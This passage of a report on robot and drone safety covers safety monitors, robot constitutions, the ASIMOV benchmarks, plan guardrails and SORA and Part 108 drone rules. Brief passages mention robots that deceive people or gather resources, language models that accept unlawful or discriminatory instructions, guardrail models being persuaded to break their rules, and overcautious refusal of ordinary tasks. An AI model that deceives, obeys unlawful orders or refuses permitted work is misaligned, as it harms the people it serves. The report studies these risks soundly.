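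A simpler rule is easier to verify. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) illustrates this with an architecture for ROS, the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of software for connecting a robot's components. The paper demonstrates the architecture on a small four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear waste stores. Ordinary ROS software plans the route and sends speed commands. A separate safety program reads the laser scanner and has one rule: stop if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres.

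Commands from the route planner pass through a small program before they reach the wheels. This program forwards them unchanged until the safety program signals a stop, then replaces them with a speed of zero. The three researchers verified both programs. They used a model checker, which explores every possible run of a program, to confirm that whenever the safety program records an obstacle as too close, it eventually records the robot as stopped. They used a second tool to prove that the forwarding logic always gives the stop priority.

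The proofs guarantee less than they may seem to. "Eventually" sets no deadline, because the model checker can't handle timing. As soon as the safety program sends the stop command, it adds the belief that it has stopped, so the proof doesn't show that the wheels have stopped turning. The proof of the forwarding logic covers a model of the program, not the Python code on the robot. The proofs don't cover braking either, and a robot that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared can stop within 5 centimetres only if it is moving at less than 0.3 metres per second.

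In a laboratory with cones and barrels, Benjumea and colleagues moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped every time it detected one within the threshold, though they don't report how many trials they ran. In simulation, the safety monitor triggered so often that they had to adjust the route planner. The prototype runs the planner and the monitor on one computer with one scanner, so a broken scanner could blind both. They acknowledge this and plan to use separate computers and duplicated sensors in a final version. They also note that a stopped robot isn't necessarily safe, for instance if it has stopped next to something hazardous.

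### What a monitor can't guarantee

A proof about a monitor holds only if the sensors measure the world correctly, the model accurately predicts the machine's movements, and a safe action is always available. Engineers can check some of these conditions while the machine is running. Auto GCAS disables itself when a system it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Disabling a monitor also removes its protection, so a household robot would need a rule to stop working whenever its monitor stops.

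Whether a safe action is available depends on the machine. A wheeled robot can brake to a standstill and a fixed-wing drone can circle, but a humanoid on a staircase may have no safe action for the next second. Two monitors can also require incompatible actions. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that might climb to avoid the ground and, in doing so, cross a forbidden boundary. Drones that must avoid both other aircraft and forbidden airspace face the same conflict, so the designer has to decide in advance which limit takes priority.

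More fundamentally, a monitor can't block a hazard that its function h can't express, and h needs quantities that the robot can measure, such as distance, speed, force or tilt. A robot can stay within every limit on those quantities while it sets down a bowl of peanuts in front of a child with a nut allergy or puts a plastic bowl on a hot stove. Benjumea and colleagues accept that their approach applies only where engineers can encode the safety property explicitly, which is often feasible in a nuclear plant but not always elsewhere.

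Some researchers are trying to broaden the range of limits a filter can express by letting people state them in ordinary language. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that such filters reduced collisions compared with an unfiltered controller. The versions that relied on camera images and language still had high collision rates on two tasks, Safe Grab and Safe Wipe, while versions that received the exact state of the scene were more reliable. A filter that learns what a sentence means is also a learned model, so nobody can check it line by line either.

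## Rules of conduct for the robot's AI model

A safety monitor works with quantities such as distance and speed, so it cannot distinguish a bowl of peanuts from a bowl of grapes. The AI model that plans a robot's actions often can, so some developers give it rules of conduct in ordinary language. The idea comes from fiction. In *I, Robot* (1950), Isaac Asimov's robots follow three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law", which forbids robots from harming humanity as a whole.

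### Rules for people instead of robots

In September 2010, two British research councils brought together roboticists, lawyers, social scientists and artists to discuss robots in the real world. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, reprint what the group wrote. Asimov's laws don't work in practice, they argue, because no robot can know every way in which a person might come to harm, and even people get confused about what instructions mean. Their main objection is that the laws address the wrong party. Robots are tools, so the law should bind the people who design, sell and use them. The group proposed five rules for those people:

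1. Don't design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm humans, except for national security.
2. Design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
3. Use design processes that assure safety and security, as for other products.
4. Don't use an illusion of emotions or intent to exploit vulnerable users.
5. Make it possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

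For the fifth rule, the group suggested a register of who is responsible for each robot, like the one for British cars. It also deleted a phrase that would have let owners build "self-defence" into a robot, such as taser shocks against thieves. China's proposed ethics standard for humanoids addresses some of the same issues.

Andra Keay, who runs the industry association Silicon Valley Robotics, offers a shorter list in Robohub's *The 5 Laws of Robotics* (2023). Robots should not kill, and they should obey the law, be good products, be truthful and be identifiable. Keay words these as rules for robots, but she rejects Asimov's belief that anyone can define behavioural rules that work everywhere. She would rely on people and institutions, including a robot registry and independent ethics boards.

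The British objection is about responsibility, so it doesn't rule out putting rules into software. A speed limit in a robot arm's controller constrains the arm, but nobody holds the arm responsible for keeping to it. Likewise, if a maker writes "do not hand hot drinks to small children" into a model's instructions and the robot does it anyway, the maker is still responsible for the burn.

### Hazards that no geometry describes

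A generalist robot takes its tasks as sentences, so it can also take rules as sentences, such as "be careful around patients". The software in a hospital cart of 2010 could not process such a rule. The generalist robot also needs these rules more than the cart did, because nobody has listed its tasks in advance.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of generalist robots into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors. A contextual hazard depends on the situation as well as on the robot's position and speed. These hazards include collisions, falls and failures of semantic safety, which means avoiding harm that depends on what things are and mean. The paper's examples include handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space heater. A laser scanner can measure the gap between the blanket and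 the heater, but the same gap would be harmless if the heater were a chest of drawers. Semantic hazards also tend to cause harm later, perhaps after the robot has left the room.

Sinha and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean that a robot's behaviour violates the values of its users or of society even though the user meant well. The fault may lie in the plan, as when a robot decides to switch off a building's electricity outside scheduled maintenance, or in the movement, as when a robot correctly plans to pick up a bag of crisps but crushes them. Sometimes the plan and the movement don't match. Sinha and colleagues also include rude gestures and more speculative risks, such as robots that deceive people or gather resources.

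Adversarial actors are people who misuse a robot or attack its software and sensors. Rules of conduct help least against them, because they will look for ways around the rules.

The taxonomy also shows why a rulebook can't be complete. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every semantic constraint a household robot might need, so whoever writes the rules depends on the model to extend them sensibly to unlisted cases.

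### How a robot constitution works

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that the model receives together with its task. The name follows Constitutional AI, a method the company Anthropic published in 2022 for training language models to follow written principles. In a simple version for robots, the model gets the rules, an image or description of the scene, and a proposed action, and must determine whether the action breaks any rule. If it does, the robot refuses or the model proposes another action.

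People who write the rules by hand tend to think of the obvious hazards. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) uses models to generate rules from real-world material, including hospital injury reports. For example, a report about a toddler scalded by tea could lead to the rule "Do not leave hot drinks within a child's reach". Thousands of reports produce many overlapping rules, which the method merges into shorter lists.

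The method then amends the rules to make them less crude. A rule against holding a knife near people would prevent a robot from helping someone cook, so an amended version might allow it while the robot is cutting food and the person is out of reach. Each exception makes the rule fit more cases but also makes the list of rules longer and harder for a person to check.

Researchers score a constitution by how often the model's verdicts match people's. Sermanet and colleagues measured agreement of up to 84.3%, and generated rules did better than handwritten rules or no rules. Those tests used models from 2024, so the comparison between kinds of rules is more useful today than the score.

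Rules may also describe the robot's own body. A rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20 kg" is useful to a model that runs on several kinds of robot, because a crate that one robot can lift safely may be too heavy for another. Both kinds of rule are only text in the model's input. They make some answers more likely, but they don't provide the mathematical guarantee that a control barrier function does.

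### What the ASIMOV benchmarks measure

The same paper introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, which is much smaller and more carefully checked. The team built it at Google DeepMind from injury reports filed by about 100 American hospitals.

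To create scenes for the benchmark, one model turns a report into a short scene and a possible action, and a second model can criticise the draft and return it for revision. In one example, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell the grandmother. The tested model has to name the most likely injury and its severity, then judge how the action would change the risk. The correct answers come from five people who answered the same questions. The benchmark has 319 such scenes in text, 287 generated videos and 164 images with a rule about the robot's body. The table gives results from September 2025.

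| Question | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which injury is most likely? | Text | 92.3% correct (average of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Is the risk highly severe? | Text | 88.7% correct (same average) |
| How would the action change the risk? | Text | 74% correct (best model) |
| How severe is the likely injury after the action? | Text | 66% correct (best model) |
| When was the last chance to intervene? | Video | Within half a second in 56% of videos (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
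| Which objects does the robot's rule allow? | Images | 38.6% of answers broke the rule (best model) |

The models were good at recognising danger in a written scene but clearly worse at judging how an action would affect it. Their 74% score on judging actions is well above the 38% a program would get by always answering "no change", but it is far from dependable. Recognising risks was also harder in video than in text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Smaller models generally did worse than large ones, which matters because a robot often needs a small model that runs quickly on board.

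The last row is perhaps the most worrying for constitutions, because the models were given the relevant rule. Even when told, for example, that the gripper is a simple clamp and can't hold an object that would rotate out of it, all three leading models pointed to an unsafe place to grip. But training helped a good deal. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on just 200 examples in which it listed each object and marked whether the rule allowed it. The trained model broke fewer rules than any of the leading models.

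Developers have since replaced the models in the table, and newer ones may well do better. But the test is easier than a real home in one respect, because the team removed text scenes on which its human raters disagreed, and a written rule is hardest to apply in such scenes.

The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests a model that directs a robot instead of answering questions about a picture. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced it on 30 July 2026. In the Gemini system, a reasoning model plans the steps and passes each one to a vision-language-action model, which moves the motors. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the benchmark tests whether the reasoning model can:

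- refuse tasks that break the robot's operating limits;
- trigger a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close;
- withhold tasks that the action model is unlikely to manage;
- ask a human for help when an instruction or scene is unclear.

In its developer's own tests, the new reasoning model Gemini Robotics ER 2 beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). It also halted a humanoid when someone was near and resumed only once the area was clear. But in a separate test of finding the critical moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, its average error was 0.96 seconds, long enough for someone walking briskly towards a robot to cover 1.5 metres.

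Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids users to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport.

A model with a good score could also lack much of what a robot needs to know at work. *ARC* (2026) calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because it doesn't determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The paper promotes its own additional layers, but the point is fair. For example, a general benchmark can't include a hospital ward's rule that the robot must leave a particular cupboard shut because it holds controlled drugs.

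### Discrimination, violence and unlawful orders

Injury reports are a poor source of rules about fairness or crime. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues tested language models on both in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025). They gave the models tasks a robot might face, such as choosing a facial expression, deciding how far to stay from someone or assigning work, and varied the description of the person. The models gave directly discriminatory answers, such as labelling "mute" people, but not "able-bodied" people, untrustworthy.

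When the researchers gave the models free-form instructions, they also accepted dangerous, violent or unlawful ones, including taking away a person's mobility aid. A monitor of speed and force would not flag a robot that slowly wheeled an empty wheelchair out of its owner's reach without touching anyone. Sinha and colleagues cite this work in warning that misuse of a robot can end in violence or law-breaking, whereas misuse of a chatbot produces harmful text.

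The tests examined answers from old language models, so they don't show how often a robot on sale today would behave this way. They do reveal a problem for any constitution that a model applies to one action at a time. A robot that stays two metres from a visitor is being polite, unless it comes closer to other visitors for no good reason, in which case it is discriminating. Nobody can tell which from the single action. A maker has to test for this before sale by changing only the description of the person and comparing the results.

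### "Clean the kitchen"

Sinha and colleagues give "clean the kitchen" as an example of an instruction with unspoken expectations, such as that the robot won't mix bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas. Refusing the instruction would also be a failure, because the task is ordinary and the user means no harm.

Suppose the constitution contains the rule "Do not combine cleaning products that produce toxic fumes". A language model has probably seen many warnings about bleach and ammonia. But to follow the rule, it has to recognise the bleach, realise that the glass cleaner contains ammonia, remember that the robot wiped the counter with bleach ten minutes ago, and notice that the counter is still wet. If it gets each step right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all four right only 89% of the time. Most robots also can't smell the fumes if the model makes a mistake.

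A narrower rule, "Use only one product on each surface", doesn't require the robot to know any chemistry. But the robot must still keep track of what it has used, and the rule prevents some legitimate cleaning. The maker could instead give the robot a single tank of mild detergent and no way to pick up other bottles. This is inherently safe design, which is much better than either rule where it's possible.

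IS-Bench tests robots on tasks in which the instruction is harmless but a hazard appears along the way. It has 161 household scenarios with 388 risks, and checks whether the robot deals with each risk at the right point in the task. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), prompting models to reason about safety step by step made them safer but less able to complete the tasks.

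### When two rules conflict

Asimov based much of his robot fiction on conflicts between his laws. In "Runaround" (1942), a robot on Mercury receives a casual order to fetch selenium that its human companions need from a dangerous pool. Its makers have strengthened its law of self-protection because it was expensive. The robot circles the pool at the distance where the laws of obedience and self-protection balance, and the men are left waiting for the selenium.

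Real rules conflict less neatly. Boden and colleagues mention a robot that monitors a vulnerable patient around the clock and sends the data to a hospital, which is useful for treatment but intrusive for the patient. In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids fetch water for residents' pills. The essay opens with somebody asking for a bath, "nice and toasty". That request is easy to handle because a valve that limits the water temperature prevents scalding whatever the robot does.

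Suppose the resident shuts the bathroom door, asks for privacy and then doesn't answer when the robot calls. If a constitution ranked preventing harm above privacy, as Asimov's first law would, the robot would keep walking in on people in the bath, because any silence carries some chance of a fall. If privacy came first, someone who had fallen could lie on the floor for hours. The model could instead weigh the two, roughly as a good carer does, but its behaviour would then be much harder to predict and test.

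For a conflict that the maker can foresee, it is probably better to write a procedure in which the robot knocks, waits one minute, then calls a member of staff. This leaves the decision with a person, as the British group wanted. It works only if the robot calls rarely enough for staff to come. Sinha and colleagues warn that robots that defer too readily could overwhelm the people they call. For conflicts that nobody foresaw, the robot still depends on the model's judgement.

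### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

Even the questions about actions in ASIMOV-2.0 only test a model's opinion, and a robot may still act unsafely after giving a correct answer. The AGENTSAFE benchmark tests for this with 8,100 hazardous instructions, organised by Asimov's three laws, and scores perception, planning and execution separately. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that even models with strong perception refused almost none of the instructions. In SafeAgentBench, an older test in a simulated home, models refused only 5–10% of hazardous instructions.

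Both results concern models from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may have improved. The benchmarks also measure a model's willingness to refuse, which is only one part of acting safely. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgements can't adequately show whether a model understands a hazard and decides safely. Their benchmark, published in November 2026, has 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 that follow events over a longer period.

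A robot can also do what its user asked but do it dangerously. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) counts these "unsafe successes" in simulation, for example when a robot puts an object where it belongs but presses it too hard against the furniture. Such successes may be common, since more than 60% of the unfiltered model's successes in the SafeLIBERO tests described earlier involved a collision. SafeVLA-Bench's scenes contain no people, so it can't yet count successes in which a robot would have hurt someone.

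This gap exists partly because the robot divides its work between two models. The reasoning model usually receives the constitution, while the action model receives a short command such as "put the cup on the table". That command leaves out that the tea is hot or that a child is at the table. Sinha and colleagues point out that a mismatch between the two layers can produce unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone. A maker that tests only the reasoning model would miss this behaviour.

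### Guardrails that check the plan

A runtime guardrail is a separate program that checks each step of a plan against rules before the robot carries it out. It resembles the safety monitors of the previous section, but it checks statements about objects and actions instead of distances and speeds. Some guardrails write the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. For the kitchen, a rule that applies to each surface might be:

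G(bleach → (¬ammonia W rinsed))

G means "at all times", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". W means that the condition before it must hold until the one after it becomes true, or forever if it never does. So once a surface has bleach on it, the robot must rinse it before putting ammonia on it. If the plan is to wipe the counter with bleach, clean the window with glass cleaner and then polish the counter with glass cleaner, the guardrail allows the first two steps and blocks the third. If the planner adds a rinse before the third step, the plan passes.

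A computer can check this rule exactly, and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the plan sounds. But somebody has to write the rule beforehand, and the robot has to label the glass cleaner as containing ammonia. If it labels the bottle "water", the guardrail will approve the dangerous plan.

*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes two further weaknesses of such guardrails. They usually stop the task instead of finding a safe way to finish it, and they struggle when a hazard emerges partway through a harmless request. Stopping can be dangerous if the robot has a pan of oil on the stove. The paper proposes a competing method, which recalls relevant safety skills during the task, but the kitchen example shows the same difficulty it criticizes.

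Another option is to use a second AI model as the guardrail. It could recognise hazards that nobody wrote down, and Sinha and colleagues suggest that a generalist robot may need a guardrail with equally broad knowledge. However, people can sometimes persuade a language model to break its rules, and a guardrail built from a similar model may have the same weakness. It should be harder to manipulate if it receives only the plan and the scene, not the user's words.

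The number of alarms will limit how strict any guardrail can be. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. Suppose a guardrail catches 90 of those mistakes and wrongly blocks 1% of the 9,900 correct movements. It would miss 10 mistakes and raise 189 alarms a day, 99 of them false. If the robot works 16 hours a day and a carer has to review each alarm, the carer will be interrupted about every five minutes and will soon start approving the alarms without looking.

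## Limits on where robots and drones may operate

Nobody can foresee every situation a robot will meet, but its maker can limit the situations in which it is meant to operate. Operating conditions are the stated places, people, weather, speeds and tasks for which the maker claims a machine is safe. The same drone may be acceptable over a turnip field but not over a football crowd, because it is much more likely to hit someone in the crowd even though it is equally likely to fall in either place.

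### The public as a boundary on the ground

For ground robots, ISO's most important boundary is the industrial environment, a workplace that excludes the public or restricts public access. Designers can therefore assume that the people near the robot are mostly adults, that someone has shown them the stop button, and that an employer maintains the floor.

If a firm invites its workers' families into a warehouse where a humanoid carries boxes, the argument for the robot's safety no longer applies, because ISO's contact limits come from tests on adults and the visitors don't know how far to stay back. A robot may also move from a staff-only area to a public one within the same building, as when a hospital cart takes the lift from a staff-only basement and comes out among visitors.

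A condition on where a robot may operate works only if the robot or a person can check it. A robot can measure its own speed and the slope of the floor, but it has no sensor that can tell whether someone is a member of the public. A door with a badge reader can keep most strangers out, while a condition such as "trained people only" depends on the site manager. The maker also has to decide what the robot does when a condition no longer holds, such as slowing down, returning to its base or going to a safe state.

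A generalist robot has no set list of tasks, but limits on where it may operate partly make up for this because the maker can still restrict who is nearby.

### How SORA grades a drone flight

Aviation authorities have turned operating conditions into a calculation. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) comes from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, which published version 2.5 in 2024. In Europe, operators use it to seek permission for flights that are too risky for the low-risk drone classes but don't need the certification that an airliner does. It has ten steps:

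1. Describe the operation, including the volume of air the drone will use.
2. Find the ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the population below.
3. Lower that class for measures that protect people on the ground.
4. Find the air risk class, from ARC-a (almost no crewed aircraft) to ARC-d (the most).
5. Lower that class if the operator can show that local traffic is lighter than usual.
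6. Determine how well the drone must avoid the remaining traffic.
7. Combine both risks into an assurance level from I to VI, called the SAIL.
8. Determine how reliably the drone must stay inside its volume.
9. Look up the safety objectives for that level.
10. Assemble the evidence for the authority.

The table gives the step 2 ground risk class for the three smallest drone sizes. A drone must meet both the size and speed limits of its column.

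| People per km² | Up to 1 m, 25 m/s | Up to 3 m, 35 m/s | Up to 8 m, 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled area with no bystanders | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

Among the populated areas, a tenfold rise in density adds one class because SORA's target is at most one death on the ground per million flight hours. Suppose a crashing drone would kill everyone in an area of 65 square metres, including the area affected by its slide and debris. Over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre, all of them outdoors, a crash would kill 0.13 people on average. To meet the target, the operator could lose control at most once in 130,000 flight hours. At ten times the population density, the limit would be once in 1.3 million hours.

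Step 7 uses a second table. A ground risk class above 7 needs full certification instead.

| Final ground risk class | ARC-a | ARC-b | ARC-c | ARC-d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

### One delivery over a suburb

A pharmacy wants to deliver medicine to a house 4 kilometres away, using a drone that is 1.5 metres across and flies at up to 30 metres per second. The drone would fly at an altitude of 80 metres over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre. The operator plans a flight corridor and adds a strip on each side where a failing drone might land. A simple rule makes each strip as wide as the drone's altitude, which is 80 metres here.

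The drone's size puts it in the second column, and its ground risk class is 6. The operator can subtract one class because most residents are indoors under roofs that the drone can't break through, and another for a tested parachute, which brings the final class to 4.

Low, uncontrolled airspace over a town is normally in air risk class c (ARC-c). If the operator can show that helicopters rarely fly there, the authority may accept ARC-b, which lowers the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from IV to III.

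For step 8, the operator looks at the area within 5.4 kilometres, the distance this drone could cover in three minutes if it flew away. If that area includes a full stadium, the operator may need a more reliable way to keep the drone in its corridor.

The safety objectives cover matters such as operator competence, maintenance, crew training, the radio link and weather limits. The SAIL determines how demanding each one is. At SAIL III, for example, nobody has to show that the drone's design follows a recognised standard. SORA requires this at a low level of rigour at SAIL IV and at the highest level at SAIL VI. The table shows how the result changes when the same drone flies elsewhere.

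| Below the drone | Initial ground class | Measures | Final ground class | Air risk | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland, 20 people per km² | 4 | Parachute | 3 | ARC-b | II |
| Suburb, 2,000 per km² | 6 | Parachute, roofs | 4 | ARC-b, after evidence | III |
| Outdoor crowd, 100,000 per km² | 8 | Parachute | 7 | ARC-c | VI |

JARUS associates SAIL II with roughly one loss of control per hundred flight hours and SAIL VI with one per million. A drone may therefore be reliable enough to fly over fields years before it is reliable enough to fly over crowds, if it ever is.

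The method depends on accurate population figures. A census counts people where they sleep, so a beach that is crowded in August may appear empty on the map. The classes also have sharp cutoffs, so a route over an area with 4,900 people per square kilometre gets a lower class than one over an area with 5,100, although the danger is practically the same.

Authorities can also assess air risk by fixed zone. PortNews' *Drones no longer need air traffic control clearance across much of Rotterdam* (2026) describes rules that took effect on 26 November 2026. In one zone of the port, commercial operators no longer need clearance from air traffic control, but they must register their flight area first. In two other zones, they don't need clearance if they stay within 30 metres of a building or other obstacle, where crewed aircraft are unlikely to fly.

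### Detect-and-avoid and the risk ratio

A pilot who can see her drone can also see a helicopter coming and move the drone out of its way. A drone flown beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) needs a detect-and-avoid system, which finds other aircraft and either steers the drone clear of them or warns an operator.

Many crewed aircraft carry ADS-B Out, a transmitter that broadcasts their GPS position, height and speed at least once a second. A drone with a receiver can pick up these broadcasts. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the FAA had approved 1,000 or more waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) by December 2025, and that most relied on these broadcasts. One drone firm told GAO that it can detect aircraft with ADS-B Out from a few miles away.

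Gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters often have no transmitter, so a drone needs cameras, microphones or a radar on the ground to detect them. People whom GAO interviewed said that cameras confuse aircraft with birds, microphones pick up wind and motorway noise, and ground radar can have a short range and is hard to move. Extra sensors also make the drone heavier and so more dangerous in a collision.

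Detection range determines how much time a drone has to avoid another aircraft. If a drone flying at 25 metres per second and a helicopter flying at 60 approach each other head-on, the gap closes at 85 metres per second. A broadcast received from 3 miles away gives almost a minute of warning, while a camera that recognises the helicopter at 1 kilometre gives 12 seconds. If the drone takes 3 seconds to decide and then descends at 5 metres per second, those 12 seconds let it get 44 metres lower before they meet. If the camera recognises the helicopter only at 600 metres, the drone gets 20 metres lower.

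Engineers measure the benefit of such a system as a risk ratio:

risk ratio = near-collisions with the system / near-collisions without it

A near-collision usually means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Collisions are too rare to count, so developers simulate a large number of encounters twice, once with the avoidance system on and once with it off. If 100 encounters end in a near-collision with it off and 18 with it on, the ratio is 0.18. The 18 must include any near-collisions that the avoidance manoeuvre itself causes. SORA sets a maximum ratio of 0.66 in ARC-b, 0.33 in ARC-c and 0.1 in ARC-d.

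The ratio depends heavily on which aircraft are in the simulation. Suppose 60% of local aircraft broadcast and the system achieves a ratio of 0.18 against them. A drone with only a receiver cannot detect the other 40%, so its overall ratio is 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.51. That meets the requirement for ARC-b but not for ARC-c, where about 82% of aircraft would have to broadcast. If the drone also has a camera that achieves 0.30 against the aircraft that don't broadcast, the overall ratio falls to 0.23.

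The ratio compares a drone's risk of near-collision with and without its avoidance system, so a good ratio doesn't mean that a place is safe to fly in. A drone with a ratio of 0.18 may have more near-collisions over a busy heliport than a drone with no system would have over an empty desert.

### The proposed US rule

The FAA wants to replace most individual waivers for BVLOS flight with a general rule, called Part 108. The law gave it until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, and an executive order had set an earlier deadline of 1 February, according to GAO. The FAA hadn't issued the rule by 3 December, when AVweb reported that it had been under White House review since 10 July. The text under review isn't public, as Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* when the FAA submitted it. What follows therefore describes the August 2025 proposal, and the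 final rule may differ.

The FAA's proposed rule for flying drones beyond line of sight would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) flying no higher than 400 feet, according to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025). These drones wouldn't need a traditional airworthiness certificate. Instead, the maker would test the design against industry standards that the FAA accepts and submit a declaration of compliance. The maker would also set the drone's limits on speed, weather and range, and operators would have to keep to them, according to *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. However, a maker eager to sell has a reason to set generous limits.

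Like SORA, the proposal classifies areas by population density. Its five categories range from the emptiest areas (Category 1) to the most crowded (Category 5), with stricter requirements as density rises. Flights over people would be legal, except over large open-air gatherings such as concerts.

Operators would need either a permit or a certificate. A permit for package delivery would allow up to 100 active drones, each weighing at most 55 pounds, over areas no denser than Category 3. Heavier drones, larger fleets or denser areas would require a certificate. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), certificate holders would have to run a safety management system and an FAA-accepted training programme, pass validation tests and accept closer oversight.

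CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes two new jobs for overseeing these drones, which nobody would fly by hand in the usual sense. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators would monitor individual flights. Neither job would require a pilot's certificate, and the company would be responsible for training the people who do them.

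How many drones one coordinator can watch depends on how often they need help at the same time. Suppose a coordinator has 20 drones, and each needs a minute of attention every five hours. That makes four calls an hour, and only about one in 15 arrives while the coordinator is busy with another. But if a sudden thunderstorm affects all 20 at once, the last drone waits 19 minutes. Average workload is therefore a poor basis for setting the number of drones per coordinator. Every drone also needs a safe action it can take without the coordinator, such as diverting to a landing site.

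### Who gives way

Small drones in the United States currently have to give way to every other aircraft. The proposal would reverse this in much of the low airspace. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the notice that reopened the question for comment in January, lists the exceptions. A BVLOS drone would have right of way over a crewed aircraft unless:

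- the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative;
- they are in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busier airports;
- the crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
- they are over a Category 5 area.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments discussed this change. The National Agricultural Aviation Association objected in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft", which include its members' crop dusters.

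The practical objection is that pilots can't give way to drones they can't see. FAA guidance allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to notice another aircraft, recognise the danger and move away. If a crop duster flying at 65 metres per second approaches the pharmacy's drone head-on, and the drone is flying at 25 metres per second, the pilot has to spot it about 1.1 kilometres away. At that distance, the drone looks as big as a pea 5 metres away, and the pilot is also busy avoiding power lines. Hang-glider pilots have told the FAA that they can't give way to drones either.

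Drone makers reply that a cheap transmitter in every low-flying aircraft would solve the problem for everyone. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but decided against it because of the cost. It hopes instead for a portable, low-cost device that would preserve a pilot's right of way. But the FAA had written a standard for an earlier beacon, and GAO found that no manufacturer had produced it, partly because of the development costs. Some pilots also don't want to be tracked.

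The proposal requires drones to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting, but only in Class B or C airspace and over Category 5 areas. CSIS argues that this confuses two risks, because population density indicates how many people a falling drone might hit but is a poor guide to how many aircraft are nearby. According to GAO, existing rules already require aircraft in Class B and C airspace to broadcast, with few exceptions. Drones would therefore need the extra sensors where nearly every aircraft has a transmitter, but not over farmland, where crop dusters often have none. CSIS would require independent detection wherever a drone is reasonably likely to meet aircraft that aren't broadcasting. That seems the better rule, although someone would have to map where these aircraft fly.

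### What GAO found missing

GAO's main criticism is about what comes after Part 108. The FAA expects that every aircraft, including drones, will eventually share its position electronically. ADS-B can't do this, because large numbers of drones could saturate its radio frequencies, and the FAA generally forbids drones to transmit on it. A drone can receive a nearby helicopter's position through ADS-B but generally can't broadcast its own. ADS-B also depends on GPS, whose signals people can jam or imitate.

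The FAA wants a new two-way technology, but GAO found no specific plan for developing one. The agency hadn't decided who would do what, what it would cost or which technical milestones it had to reach. Its roadmap schedules work on detect-and-avoid from 2024 to 2030 but lists no milestones after 2026. Officials said they had few resources and had used them on the rule for flights beyond visual line of sight and on waivers, which they must assess case by case. GAO recommended that the FAA set roles, costs and milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed. Congress wants an integrated plan for the future airspace by May 2027.

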